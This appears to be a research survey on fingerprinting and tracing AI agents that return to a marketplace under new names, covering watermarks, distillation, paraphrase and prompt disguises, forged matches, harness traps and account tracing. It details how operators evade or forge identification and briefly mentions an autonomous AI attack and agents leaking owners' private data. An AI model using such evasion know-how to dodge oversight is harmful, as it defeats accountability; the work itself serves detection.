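Others have found the same kind of mark less durable. In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted six kinds of mark in Qwen2.5-3B. They then fine-tuned the marked models on four datasets, and separately pruned them in four ways, removing 20% or 50% of the weights. Hong and colleagues tested some of the same marks after merging, in 12 combinations of model and merging method, and the last column gives the average of their results.

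| Planted mark | What it consists of | Fine-tunings survived | Prunings survived | Average success after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain & Hash | Fixed replies to 10 secret questions | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | Not tested |
| Instructional Fingerprinting | A fixed reply to 8 secret questions | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 36% |
| Scalable Fingerprinting | Unlikely replies to 1,024 secret questions | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2% |
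| CTCC | A reaction to links between successive messages | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 40% |
| Semantically conditioned watermark | A statistical pattern in the wording of maths answers | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0% |
| PROSE | Particular sentence structures in the conclusions of answers | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | Not tested |

Chain & Hash survived fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, in Llama-3-8B but not in Qwen2.5-3B. How well a mark lasts therefore depends on the model as well as on how the developer planted it. Merging did the most damage to the older marks, presumably because the other model's weights dilute the small changes that hold the mark. Some marks were already weak before any alteration. CTCC, for example, worked only 62% of the time on Qwen3-8B, so part of its poor result on that model may come from how Hong and colleagues planted it.

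SimPrint survived every alteration in its trial, including all 12 merges. It spreads the owner's 64-bit code over the answers to 192 ordinary two-answer questions, and the extra 128 bits correct errors. Each group of eight answers forms one symbol, and the developer can recover the code even if eight of the 24 symbols are wrong or 16 are missing. SimPrint and PROSE were the most durable marks in these trials, but each was tested only by the team that invented it.

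### Who can plant a mark

Only someone who can train the weights, usually the developer, can plant a mark. A company that sells LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to someone else's model, can also mark its adapters. In tests by Russinovich and colleagues, recognising a marked adapter took at most two questions.

A marketplace cannot add a mark to a model that operators have already downloaded, and it needs the developer's help to check for an existing one because the questions that reveal it are secret. If the developer planted no mark, the investigator has to rely on the model's natural fingerprints. A mark that survives fine-tuning, compression or merging identifies the model but not the operator.

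A developer who licenses a model privately can put a different mark in each customer's copy, so that a match points to one licensee and comes much closer to identifying the operator. Customers could pool their copies to find and suppress the replies that differ, so Russinovich and colleagues propose that every pair of copies share at least two questions, which would take at least 90 questions for ten copies. Marking each copy differently doesn't work for an open model, because everyone downloads the same file.

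### Distillation

Distillation is the hardest alteration to detect. An operator can train a different model (the student) on answers from the model behind a banned agent (the teacher), so comparing the two models' weights does not reveal the connection.

Secret questions also fail because the student learns from the teacher's answers to ordinary questions and never sees the secret ones or their replies. Sun and colleagues trained students on 1,000 examples from marked teachers and varied the share of maths questions from 0% to 80%. The five older marks disappeared every time.

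PROSE often survived because its mark is part of the teacher's ordinary answers. The developer trains the teacher to arrange the conclusions of its maths answers in certain ways, regardless of the words or numbers, and a student trained on those answers learns to do the same. Sun and colleagues tested a student on 100 new maths questions and required at least 22 marked answers for a match. The student gave 57 marked answers when maths questions made up 5% of its training examples, and about 90 when they made up a larger share.

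The student did not pass the test when its training examples included no maths questions. An operator who knew the marked subject could avoid it and still copy the teacher's abilities in other areas. The developer keeps the subject secret, so it may be hard to find out, but an operator who only needs an agent to write insurance letters might avoid it by accident.

If no mark survives, the investigator can use a writing classifier such as ATLAS to look for the teacher's style. But this identifies only a family of models, and a resemblance to that family doesn't show that the operator distilled the student. An honest newcomer may have chosen an open model that its developer had already distilled from that family.

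## When the agent's wording, language or instructions have been changed

An operator can make a model harder to recognise without changing its weights. For example, the operator of the agent that sells summaries of company accounts can write a stricter system prompt, or connect a search tool that gives the model passages from annual reports. Both change the model's input. The operator can also have a second model reword each summary or translate it into German, which changes only what the customer reads.

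If an investigator could open both agents' weight files, the weights would still match exactly. Without that access, the evidence has to come from the agent's answers and actions. Liu and colleagues list factors that disturb this evidence even when the model stays the same, including system prompts, refusal policies, filters on incoming messages, the amount of text in the model's context, and sampling settings. Each change affects some kinds of evidence more than others.

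| Change around the model | Evidence it weakens | Evidence it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| A second model paraphrases the answers | Word choice and sentence structure | Layout and content of the answers, choices between options, order of actions |
| The agent answers in another language | Word choice and grammar | Layout and content of the answers, choices between options |
| A strict system prompt | The model's usual format, the name it gives, its pattern of refusals | Choices between options, if the agent still answers such questions |
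| Retrieved text and tool output | Word choice and content | Choices between options, order of actions |

A paraphrasing model rewrites only finished text, so it cannot change which page the agent opened first or which of six animals it chose. A strict prompt can change such choices, because the model follows it while deciding what to do. If the prompt tells the agent to refuse every question outside its subject, all models refuse the same questions, and their refusals no longer distinguish them.

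### Thirteen models in three applications

Siposova (2026), in *From Lab to Wild*, measured some of these effects for Lasso Security, a company that sells protection for AI applications. The test, published in May, used the probing method LLMmap with stored references for about 52 models. Siposova ran a customer-service chatbot, an email assistant, and a research assistant that searches the web and a document store on 13 models each, which gives 39 runs per setting. The models were old by then, including six versions of Llama 3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku.

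| Setting | What the model is told | Exact model named | Right family or developer, at least | Right model among the five closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | Nothing | 24 of 39 (61.5%) | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Default agent | The application's normal prompt, with tools | 20 of 39 (51.3%) | 87.2% | 76.9% |
| German | To reply only in German, with tools | 15 of 39 (38.5%) | 59.0% | 61.5% |
| Restrictive prompt | To refuse to identify itself, keep to a rigid format and call a tool on every turn | 7 of 39 (17.9%) | 48.7% | 35.9% |

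With so few runs, only large differences can be distinguished from chance. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant differences were that the restrictive prompt did worse than the bare model (p ≈ 0.001) and the default agent (p ≈ 0.022). The drop from the bare model to the default agent could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 23.1 percentage points to a gain of 2.6. German did worse than the bare model when Siposova compared just those two (p = 0.035), but the difference was not significant after the correction. The effective sample is also smaller than the number of runs suggests, because the 39 runs of the bare model, which has no application around it, are three attempts at each of 13 models.

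An investigator could accept a low success rate if the tool showed which of its answers to trust. LLMmap offers two such signals, the distance to the closest reference and the gap between the closest and second-closest references. For the bare model, the median distance was 23.9 when the answer was right and 35.3 when it was wrong, and the median gap was 12.7 against 4.7. Both signals also worked for the default agent. In German and under the restrictive prompt, neither separated right answers from wrong ones. Under the restrictive prompt, the right answers had a slightly larger median distance than the wrong ones (33.9 against 31.8), which Siposova attributes to noise. With only seven right answers to compare, the test could have missed a modest difference, but a marketplace still could not have used the signals to sort good matches from bad.

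Siposova also let an AI agent question the applications in its own way and guess the underlying model. It guessed correctly in three of 39 runs with the default prompt and one of 39 with the restrictive prompt. About 86% of its guesses were Claude or GPT models, though these made up only four of the 13 models.

This study comes from a vendor, Lasso Security, which has a commercial interest in the risks it describes. It covers one tool, one strict prompt and one foreign language. The default agents combined tools, memory and retrieved text, so the results cannot show which of these interfered with identification. LLMmap's developers had warned that aggressive prompts lower its accuracy. Even on bare models, it scored well below the roughly 81% they had reported for this version.

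Other methods may work better when prompts change. Li and colleagues, who tailor their questions to the agent, found that their method stayed effective when they varied the system prompt, sampling settings and prompting strategy. Hong and colleagues recovered the full code of their planted mark from three open models after changing the system prompt, and again after rewording the questions.

### Choices, retrieved text and narrow tasks

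A model choosing between fixed options doesn't choose its own wording, so a new task or format should affect its choices less than it affects free text. Yan and colleagues recorded the preferences of seven models in a neutral setting, then questioned the same models while they looked up the weather or a flight. Using ten answers, they identified the right model 99.8% of the time in the neutral setting, 99.1% with the weather task and 98.9% with the flight task. The lowest rate for any model was 94.1%.

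Sampling settings also mattered little. When Yan and colleagues set the temperature to 1.0, accuracy with five questions fell by 2.7 percentage points. But a prompt like Siposova's restrictive one might make the agent refuse to answer, and then there would be no choices to compare.

Models are harder to identify from free text when the task supplies the content. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, trained a classifier to tell apart eight models, each from a different family, and tested it on kinds of task it had not seen. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The classifier identified the model correctly for 95.3% of answers that gave advice or argued a case, 87.8% of creative pieces and 84.7% of explanations. It was right for only 35.9% of answers that rewrote a given passage and 39.4% of those that combined four supplied notes into one text.

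An agent that builds its answers from retrieved documents does much the same job as the one with the four notes. The agent that summarises company accounts may therefore be hard to recognise from its reports, even if its operator has not tried to disguise it. The investigator would learn more by asking it for advice.

An agent's retriever can also help identify it. The retriever picks which stored passages the model reads, and different retrievers pick different passages for the same query. *The TellTail of Embeddings* (2026) describes queries designed to make one particular retriever return passages on a chosen topic, here Harry Potter. If the agent's answer turns to Harry Potter, it probably uses that retriever. The method identified the retriever from the final answers alone in more than 90% of cases. Sharing both a model and a retriever is stronger evidence that two agents are the same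 than sharing a model alone, but many unrelated agents use the same popular retrievers.

### Answers in another language

A reference made from English text is of limited use against an agent that writes Chinese. When Modarres and colleagues trained their classifier on English answers, it identified the right model out of eight for 81.4% of English answers, 39.0% of Chinese answers and 34.8% of Persian ones. When trained on Persian and tested on English, it was right 19.7% of the time. Grammar and vocabulary habits carried over badly between languages, while layout and overall meaning carried over better.

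An investigator can collect references in the agent's own language, where Modarres and colleagues found the same broad pattern as in English. Another option is to put the same question to every candidate model and subtract the average of their answers, which leaves the differences between them. Subtracting the average raised the accuracy of a classifier trained on English to 59.1% for Chinese and 44.8% for Persian. This method requires access to all the candidates and works only if the agent's model is among them.

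Translating the agent's answers back into English may look simpler. Siposova advises against it for LLMmap, because translation changes the fingerprint too.

### Paraphrases, translations and summaries

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, asked five chat models the same questions and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each answer. It was right 97.1% of the time. They then had another model, GPT-4o mini, paraphrase the answers, translate them into Chinese or summarise them, and trained new classifiers on the rewritten text. These classifiers still did well on paraphrases and translations.

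An investigator is more likely to have references made from original text and a suspect text that an unknown model has reworded. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (Armstrong, 2026) tested that situation with summaries of financial risks written by seven models. One classifier was trained only on original summaries, while another, which looks at short sequences of characters, was also trained on rewritten ones.

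| Test | Models to choose from | Original text | Paraphrase | Translation | Hardest rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, Yin and colleagues, trained on rewritten text | 5 | 97.1% | 91.4% | 91.8% (into Chinese) | 58.1% (summary) |
| Modarres and colleagues | 8 | 81.4% | 71.9% | Not tested | 55.9% (paraphrase, with formatting and punctuation removed) |
| Armstrong, trained on original text | 7 | 98.7% | 53.1% | 96.7% (into another language and back) | 29.0% (rewritten in the style of companies' official filings) |
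| Armstrong, trained on rewrites as well | 7 | Not given | 99.8% | 99.8% (into another language and back) | 99.3% (same style) |

The two Armstrong rows use different classifiers, but that explains little of the gap on paraphrases. The character-based classifier also scored only 51.0% on them when trained on original text alone. The results depend mainly on whether the classifier has seen that kind of rewriting before. When Armstrong left each kind of rewriting out of the training in turn, accuracy on the missing kind still averaged 95.7%, with a low of 83.4%. But all four kinds came from the same experimental setup, so this is weak evidence about an unknown rewriter, for which the 53% is the safer guide.

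Some traces of the source model survive a paraphrase. Some are in the layout, since Modarres and colleagues told their paraphraser to keep the paragraphs and lists. A classifier that used only layout, punctuation and length scored 52.4% on original answers, 48.1% on paraphrases, and 23.1% on paraphrases with the formatting and punctuation removed. The other traces are probably in the content, such as which points a model raises and how much detail it gives. A summary discards much of that, which would explain why summaries were the hardest case for Sun, Yin and colleagues.

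Shorter texts are also harder to trace to a model. From 50 words of paraphrased and stripped text, Modarres and colleagues could name the model only 22% to 27% of the time. An agent's short messages to customers would therefore provide very little evidence of which model wrote them.

### When the classifier recognises the rewriter

*A Ship of Theseus* (2023) found that when a language model paraphrases a text, it shifts the style towards its own, and classifiers then fail to identify the original author. They may well identify the paraphrasing model as the author instead.

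*Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) shows that such a style may reveal little about the source. The study trained a detector on pairs of maths problems, each made up of a human-written original and a language model's rewording. The detector mostly learned how models phrase and frame a problem when they rewrite it, and this carried over to rewrites by other models. It could recognise that a language model had rewritten the problem, but this did not identify which model.

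Armstrong's results follow the same pattern. After rewriting, a classifier could still separate the summaries from human-written financial text almost perfectly, although the human texts were extracts from filings, which made the task easier. But a second kind of classifier, based on a neural network, named the right model for only 9.4% of the texts in the filing style. Random guessing among the seven models would be right 14.3% of the time, so the rewriting had pointed the classifier to the wrong models.

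One safeguard is to let the classifier decline to name a model when more than one remains plausible. With this safeguard, Armstrong's classifier named a single wrong model for only 0.3% of the texts after ordinary paraphrasing. With the filing style, it did so for 40.8% of the texts overall and 85.7% of those from one source model. These errors occurred without any attempt to frame another model, so a marketplace that relied on such a classifier could blame the wrong model for an honest agent's reports simply because the agent's operator had them edited into a formal style.

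Rewriting can also create false links between agents. Suppose a banned agent ran on Gemini, and an honest newcomer runs on Llama but has Gemini correct its English. The newcomer's reports would carry Gemini's habits, so a comparison of style could match the two agents. Gemini would have worked on both agents' texts, but only to correct the English in the newcomer's.

### Forged matches

A provider can also produce a match deliberately. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, studied providers that advertise a strong model and secretly serve a cheaper one. They showed that such a provider can tune a weaker model so that it often passes as a stronger one from the same family under three published tests. When the two models came from different families, this worked far less reliably on two of the three tests.

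They studied overcharging, but the same ability could be used to shift blame. A dishonest operator could make an agent resemble the model a competitor's agent runs on, cheat customers and then abandon the agent's name. An investigator who trusted the fingerprint would look for the culprit among the users of that model. The fingerprint of an agent's answers can therefore support an accusation, but it is not enough to justify one on its own.

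Weights are harder to forge, as the failed attempt to give Llama2-7B the weight fingerprint of Qwen2.5-7B showed.

### What a disguise costs

An operator who disguises an agent arguably has to accept either worse work or more effort. A poor rewrite puts off customers, and a good one takes a capable model and some checking. Bad work does the most harm to a newcomer without ratings. Zhang, Li and Wang describe a similar conflict for the forger, who wants to pass the test, keep the model useful and spend little. They prove, for a simplified case, that a small adjustment cannot make a weaker model behave like a stronger one on every possible input.

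Their own results support only half of the argument. The forged models lost at most 2.4 percentage points on three standard benchmarks, so the disguise barely reduced their quality. But they gained none of the ability of the models they imitated. In one pair, the imitation solved 8.7% of a set of school maths problems and the real model solved 49.6%. In the closest pair, the imitation solved 78.0% and the real model 85.5%.

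An investigator can use this gap to detect an imitation by testing the model on new maths problems. If the test should wrongly fail the real model at most 1% of the time and catch the imitation at least 90% of the time, it would need fewer than 20 problems for the first pair and more than 300 for the second. The test works only against a model weaker than the one it imitates, because a stronger model would not fail for lack of ability.

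The main drawback of rewriting is the extra work. Each answer needs another call to a model, and an agent that sells financial summaries must also make sure that no figure changes. The classifier results measure how well the source could still be recognised, not what a customer would pay for the rewritten text.

A strict prompt takes the least effort of all, since an operator writes it only once. Siposova recommends such prompts to honest companies as protection against attackers, so having one is not evidence of evasion. A whitewashed agent also has an easier task than a forger, because it only has to stop resembling its past self and doesn't claim to be a model whose ability it might fail to match. The restrictive prompt in the Lasso Security test hid the exact model in 32 of 39 runs, compared with 15 for the bare model. Siposova did not measure how well the three applications still served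 their users under that prompt, so any loss of quality is unknown.

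## Telling apart agents that run the same model

Suppose a marketplace lists a million agents, one of which is a banned agent under a new name. If 20% of the agents run the banned agent's model, an investigator who identifies every agent's model correctly still has 200,000 candidates.

Each bit of identifying information halves the number of candidates, so singling out one agent among a million takes about 20 bits (log₂ 1,000,000 = 19.9). A trait that a share p of all agents have supplies log₂(1/p) bits. Knowing that an agent runs a model used by a fifth of all agents therefore supplies log₂(1/0.2) = 2.3 bits, and the other 17.6 have to come from other clues.

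| Share of agents with the trait | Candidates left out of a million | Bits supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200,000 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 6.6 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 13.3 |
| One agent only | 1 | 19.9 |

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal analysis, treats linking an AI's actions to the human in charge of it as the first problem of AI identity. Without a way to tell identical copies apart, the law may hold one person responsible for what another person's agent did. Within a single system, the usual remedy is to give every agent an ID. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends persistent IDs that distinguish individual agents and not just models, so that logs show which of several identical agents acted. But an operator who whitewashes an agent brings it back without its old ID.

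### A model that only one operator has

A model match is much stronger evidence when the operator has fine-tuned the model and kept the file private. Suppose the banned agent ran an open model that its operator had trained further on insurance letters and never released. A newcomer that runs this version, or a descendant of it, almost certainly belongs to the same operator, so the match alone supplies nearly all of the 20 bits. Some doubt remains because the operator may have sold, licensed or lost the file.

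The test has to tell the private version from its public parent, because a match with the parent would leave every agent built on that parent as a candidate. The trajectory method of Tang and colleagues is poor at telling the two apart. The test also needs a very low false positive rate. At 1%, about 10,000 of the million agents would match the private model by mistake.

An investigator who can open both agents' weight files will find identical weights if the operator has reused the model unchanged, and no separate training run would produce the same billions of numbers. If the service returns token probabilities, the ellipsoid test of Finlayson and colleagues can distinguish even neighbouring versions of a model. But most operators probably rent or download a popular model, and agents that run the same model differ only in the prompts, settings and software around it.

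### Matching system prompts

White and colleagues first tried to recognise system prompts the way they had recognised base models, by training a classifier on labelled conversations. Given two prompts, it picked the right one 91% of the time on average. Its accuracy was nearly 99% when one prompt was a short summary of the other, but below 80% when one was a paraphrase of the other. With many prompts, even a fine-tuned language model was right only about 63% of the time.

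This approach cannot cover a marketplace. At about 1,000 labelled conversations per prompt, 200,000 agents with their own prompts would require 200 million. An operator can make the conversations collected for a prompt out of date by editing a few lines of it. The investigator also has to know which prompt produced each training conversation, and operators keep their prompts secret.

White and colleagues therefore trained a model to answer a different question, namely whether two conversations come from the same agent:

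1. Their detective agent talks to many agents whose prompts they know.
2. They pair up conversations on the same subject. Half of the test pairs share a system prompt and half do not, but the base model is always the same within a pair, so differences between models cannot help.
3. They delete the detective's side and give both transcripts to a neural network called a cross-encoder. It reads the two together, so it can weigh a phrase in one against a phrase in the other.
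4. The network learns to output the probability that the prompts are the same.
5. They test it on five prompts that it never saw in training, after training it on 15 others.

The network learns how different prompts make agents differ in general, so an investigator can use it to compare a banned agent with a newcomer without training data from either. Saved conversations with the banned agent are enough.

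The AUROC was 0.768 with one conversation per agent, 0.83 with five and 0.943 with 50. Simply counting shared words gave 0.590. A network that encoded the two conversations separately reached 0.752, so reading them together added little.

At one threshold a marketplace could choose, a single conversation per agent correctly matched 36.7% of the pairs with the same prompt and wrongly matched 9.5% of the pairs with different prompts. With 50 conversations per agent, the test correctly matched 76.1% and wrongly matched 7.3%. Among the 200,000 agents that run the banned agent's model, a 7.3% error rate would produce about 14,600 false matches, and the test would miss the real one about a quarter of the time. Testing every candidate with 50 conversations would take ten million in total. The method is therefore better suited to checking a few suspects than to searching a whole marketplace.

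The prompts in this test were short descriptions of a style, such as "warm and supportive" or "concise". Real prompts with a company's own rules might be easier to tell apart, but prompts from rivals selling the same service might be harder.

The comparison still works after the agent's replies are rewritten. When White and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rephrase every reply, the AUROC fell by 0.10, but using ten pairs of conversations raised it back to 0.94. They think the network relies more on what an agent says than on how it says it. In conversations of 24 turns, extracts from the first six turns gave an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for later extracts, so an investigator would learn more from several short conversations than from one long one.

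White and colleagues also tested the network on agents whose prompts they did not know. They held 50 conversations with each of five airlines' customer-service assistants, then removed the airlines' names and replaced destinations and flight details. The AUROC was 0.867 for single extracts and 0.927 when they pooled 50. The airlines' different policies may have helped, because an assistant for an airline that allows one free bag gives different answers from one for an airline that allows two.

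A second trial used conversations from suspected scammers on Bluesky, Truth Social and WhatsApp, and the network had to decide whether two conversations involved the same account. The AUROC was 0.96, but much of this came from scripted messages that the scammers reused, and without them it was 0.81. A reused script is itself a useful link for an investigator, but an operator can easily replace it.

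### Asking for random sequences

*FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model's whole configuration, including its sampling settings. The method prompts the model for a sequence of 500 symbols drawn at random from two options, such as "car" and "sun", then treats "car" as 0 and "sun" as 1 and measures how far the sequence is from true randomness.

Language models are bad at simulating a fair coin toss between two words. To do it well, a model would have to give both words about the same probability and leave the choice to sampling. With most pairs of words, the two probabilities were within a factor of two of each other less than a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, the model gave one word a much higher probability. This imbalance depends on the weights, the system prompt and everything the model has written so far. The temperature also affects how often the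 less likely word appears.

One measurement is how often the sequence switches from one symbol to the other. The sequence 0101101001 switches at seven of its nine steps, or 78%, while a fair coin would switch half the time on average. A model that avoids repeating itself would show such a high rate over hundreds of symbols. Richardeau and colleagues calculate 57 such measurements, 31 of them from tests that the US standards institute NIST published for checking random number generators in cryptography. One classifier uses the measurements to identify the base model, and a second, trained only on that model's configurations, identifies the configuration. Richardeau and colleagues combine several answers in the same way as CAPTA.

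The benchmark has 237 configurations of 25 open models. Each model appears at four temperatures without a system prompt and under four system prompts at a single temperature. Richardeau and colleagues added quantized versions of four models and five copies with the refusals removed. The method identified the right configuration 60% of the time with 8 requests, 77% with 32 and 83% with 64. LLMmap, which they retrained for this task, reached at most 33%.

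*FLIPS* is better than LLMmap at telling a model from a copy whose weights have been edited so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. LLMmap usually identifies the copy as the original, because its developers designed it to ignore such changes. *FLIPS* recognised the five altered copies 75% of the time. A marketplace could use this to detect when an agent that passed a safety check now runs an altered model.

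System prompts were the hardest part of a configuration to recognise. The method recognised a prompt that encourages harmful answers 86% of the time, but it recognised two prompts that differed only in a political persona just 57% and 55% of the time. Two sellers of the same service may well use prompts as similar as these.

These figures come from a closed-set test. For the open-set test, Richardeau and colleagues removed 10% of the configurations from the references. The method recognised 41% of the removed configurations as unknown, and only 23% of the configurations it labelled unknown were correctly labelled. This is 2.4 times better than labelling at random, but far too weak for a marketplace where most newcomers will not be in the references. In 91% of the tests on unknown configurations, the closest known one differed in a single respect, such as the prompt or the temperature. An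 honest newcomer could therefore match a banned agent that runs the same model with a similar prompt.

An earlier version of the study gave much higher figures, including 96.2% with eight requests, because of an error in the code. Some NIST tests give no result when a sequence is too unbalanced, and the code filled each gap with the average for the same configuration, calculated from the training and test data together. The filled-in values therefore gave the classifier information about the correct answer. Three researchers at another laboratory reported the error, and without it the original method reached only 24.6%. Richardeau and colleagues then improved the method, which now reaches 60% with eight requests.

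Fingerprinting an agent by the random sequences it generates relies on the operator not trying to cheat. An agent with a code tool could run a real random number generator, although its output would pass the NIST randomness tests too well for a language model. The investigator also needs reference sequences from the banned agent's configuration. Richardeau and colleagues used 300, which a marketplace would have to collect before the agent disappears.

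### Recognising the harness

The harness leaves evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. Pasquini and colleagues built a trap that imitates a control system for a fleet of servers. Its log appears to leak three passwords and access tokens, and an attacking agent needs one of them to continue. Some harnesses mask secrets in a tool's output before the model reads it, each by its own rules.

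| Secret in the log | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password inside a web address | Whole | Shortened | Whole | Whole |
| Access token in two parts | Shortened | Whole | Whole | Whole |
| Access token in three parts | Shortened | Shortened | Whole | Whole |

Among these four harnesses, an agent that logs in with the complete three-part token is using OpenCode or Claude Code. An agent that tries a shortened token is using Hermes Agent if the middle is replaced by three full stops, or OpenClaw if it is replaced by the single ellipsis character.

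The trap then holds one request for 150 seconds without replying. Some harnesses stop the command after a fixed period, while others let it run and return control to the model, which starts sending other requests. Finally, the trap asks the agent to check several servers and takes a second or two to answer each check. The checks overlap if the harness runs tool calls in parallel. Otherwise, each check starts only after the previous answer.

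Pasquini and colleagues wrote the rules in advance from the default settings in the source code of about 20 harnesses, so the trap can recognise a harness that has never attacked it. They tested four harnesses with six models and identified the right harness in 92% of runs. In 44% of runs the evidence left only one possible harness, which was always the right one. In the other runs they relied on weaker hints, because a model can produce some of the same effects itself, such as running a command in the background. Three hints were wrong, and three sessions were too short to show anything. Claude Code ran only with Claude Opus 5, so the test cannot fully separate that harness from its model.

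A marketplace could observe timeouts and overlapping requests on its own server without using fake passwords. However, a harness that a quarter of agents use provides only two bits of identifying information. An operator's home-made harness would provide much more, as a private model does.

Two agents that click and scroll differently may still run the same model in different harnesses, as Lugoloobi and colleagues showed in their page-action tests.

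### What an agent picks up from its owner

Personal agents can remember past conversations and read their owner's files. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied whether this makes agents resemble their owners. Owners on Moltbook verify their agents with a public post on X, so the researchers could compare 10,659 agents with their owners' X accounts. The agents ran in OpenClaw, where owners can edit the files that make up the system prompt.

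Luo and colleagues measured 43 traits, covering subjects, values, mood and style, and found that agents resembled their own owners more than chance would explain on 37 of them. The resemblance was weak, with a typical correlation of about 0.07 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The strongest, for the share of capital letters, was 0.17. Earlier research put the consistency of one person's style across two platforms at 0.10 to 0.15, so style is weak evidence even for linking one person's own accounts.

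Agents also resembled their owners when the owners had not written a public description for them, which suggests that some of the resemblance comes from everyday use. What an agent remembers about its owner can reveal much more than its style. About 35% of the agents disclosed sensitive personal information about their owners, such as occupation, health or finances, that was not in the public description. If a banned agent and a newcomer mention the same employer and illness, they probably have the same owner. Luo and colleagues compared agents with owners, not with other agents of the same owner, so the strength of such links is unknown.

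### From the agent to an account

None of these traits identifies the operator. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the victim sees what the agent does, but not the account that pays for its model. The company that hosts the model sees the account and the text the model processes, but not what the agent does with the answers. In 2026, for example, Hugging Face detected an autonomous attack on its systems, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in one of its own evaluations. The source of the attack became clear only when the two investigations connected.

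Chocron and colleagues propose a way to join the two halves. An authorised investigator sends the agent a message containing a unique code, such as a return number, and notes the time. The agent passes the message to its model, and the hosting company records it. The investigator then asks the company to search its logs from a short period around that time for the code, which leads to the customer's account. If a banned agent and a newcomer lead to the same account, they very probably have the same operator. The investigator must trace the banned agent early, because the company may keep its logs only for a limited time.

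An operator who expects this can destroy the code by having software reword every message before it reaches the hosted model. Chocron and colleagues therefore also hide a combination of ordinary properties in the conversation, such as the customer's mood or a habit of speech. The investigator secretly picks, say, five from a list of 30, which allows 142,506 combinations. If each property occurred independently in one conversation in ten, all five would occur together in one in 100,000. The agent must need these properties to do its work, so that removing them also makes its answers worse.

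In tests by Chocron and colleagues, the codes almost always identified the right session when the operator did not try to evade them, and the combinations withstood rewriting. The method requires the hosting company's cooperation and doesn't cover agents whose operators run the model on their own computers.

### Combining the evidence

An investigator has to rely on several clues together, and the operator can change most of them.

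| Clue | What the operator has to do to change it | Why unrelated agents may share it |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | Choose another one and check that the agent still works | A few models are very popular |
| Private model | Train another one | Someone sold, licensed or stole the file |
| System prompt | Rewrite a text | Many operators copy the same template |
| Sampling settings | Change a number | Most operators may keep the defaults |
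| Harness and tools | Install another harness and reconnect the tools | A few harnesses are very popular |
| Memory | Delete it and lose what the agent has learned | Agents serve the same customers or the same employer |
| Hosting account | Open another account, perhaps with new payment details | Several operators use one reseller's account |

Memory and private models are the hardest things for a returning agent to give up because they help it do its job. An agent that remembers how each customer likes their summaries is more useful than one with no memories, but those memories can also link it to its old name.

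Suppose a newcomer shares the banned agent's model (used by 20% of agents) and harness (25%), and passes the system prompt test with 50 conversations, as 7.3% of unrelated agents would. If the three clues are independent, then in a population of 1,000,000 agents, 1,000,000 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.073 = 3,650 unrelated agents would match on all three. But clues often overlap. An operator who uses Claude Code probably also runs Claude, so the harness adds little once the investigator knows the model.

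The date an agent joined can narrow the search as much as a fingerprint does. If only 2,000 agents joined in the week after the ban, about seven would match on all three clues by chance. The investigator could then check those few for shared memories or accounts. An operator can avoid this by waiting a few months before bringing the agent back.

Honest operators also change their agents' configurations, so a change alone is not evidence of whitewashing. White and colleagues point out that operators revise system prompts far more often than they change models, and suggest using their test to detect these unannounced revisions. If an operator moves an honest agent to a newer model, rewrites its prompt to suit, and adds a tool for reading tables, the agent might fail every comparison with its own work from the previous week, although it has kept its name and customers.

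## Turning a match into a decision

After a test, a marketplace has a score and must decide what to do about a seller. The match may be wrong because the test makes mistakes, and a correct match may still point to the wrong seller because many sellers run the same model. A marketplace can limit both errors by settling its rules before it sees any result:

1. Write down the claim, for example that a newcomer runs the model that a banned agent ran.
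2. Record the references under the conditions of the test, including the harness, and then leave them alone.
3. Set the threshold using agents whose models the marketplace already knows.
4. Allow "unknown" as a verdict beside "match" and "no match".
5. Repeat the test in fresh sessions, and fix the number of repeats in advance.
6. Look for evidence of a different kind.
7. Record the scores, the dates and the error rates.

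Wang and colleagues follow similar rules when they check a coding service's claim about its model. They freeze the references, calibrate the threshold on separate data, and report whether the behaviour supports the claim, contradicts it, or matches none of the references.

The threshold for a match should stay fixed, and other evidence should count separately, after the test. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* discusses forensic examiners who accept a weaker resemblance when the rest of the case looks strong. Their view of the case comes from police and prosecutors and may be slanted, and a lower threshold puts innocent suspects at greater risk. An investigator who has just read a banned agent's angry reviews could likewise accept too weak a match.

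Counting unknown verdicts in the total can make a test look more accurate than it is. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, criticised a study in which handwriting examiners made 3,713 decisions about samples by different writers. They wrongly matched 114, which the study reported as a false positive rate of 3.1%. Without the inconclusive decisions, the rate was 3.6%. A marketplace should publish both figures. It can use the rate across all tests to predict how many honest newcomers it will flag, and the rate across definite verdicts to judge how far to trust them.

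The true error rate can be above zero even if a test finds no errors. Sun and colleagues found no false positives in 100 answers from each of three unmarked models, and calculated an upper limit for the true rate. With 95% confidence, the limit after 100 error-free trials is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 error-free trials.

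### How many flags are right

Suppose 10,000 newcomers join a marketplace, and 100 of them are banned sellers under new names. The marketplace checks each newcomer's model once. For illustration, assume the check performs like the text-only lineage test that Han and colleagues reported, which found 40% of related pairs and wrongly matched 1% of unrelated ones. Real error rates on a marketplace could be quite different.

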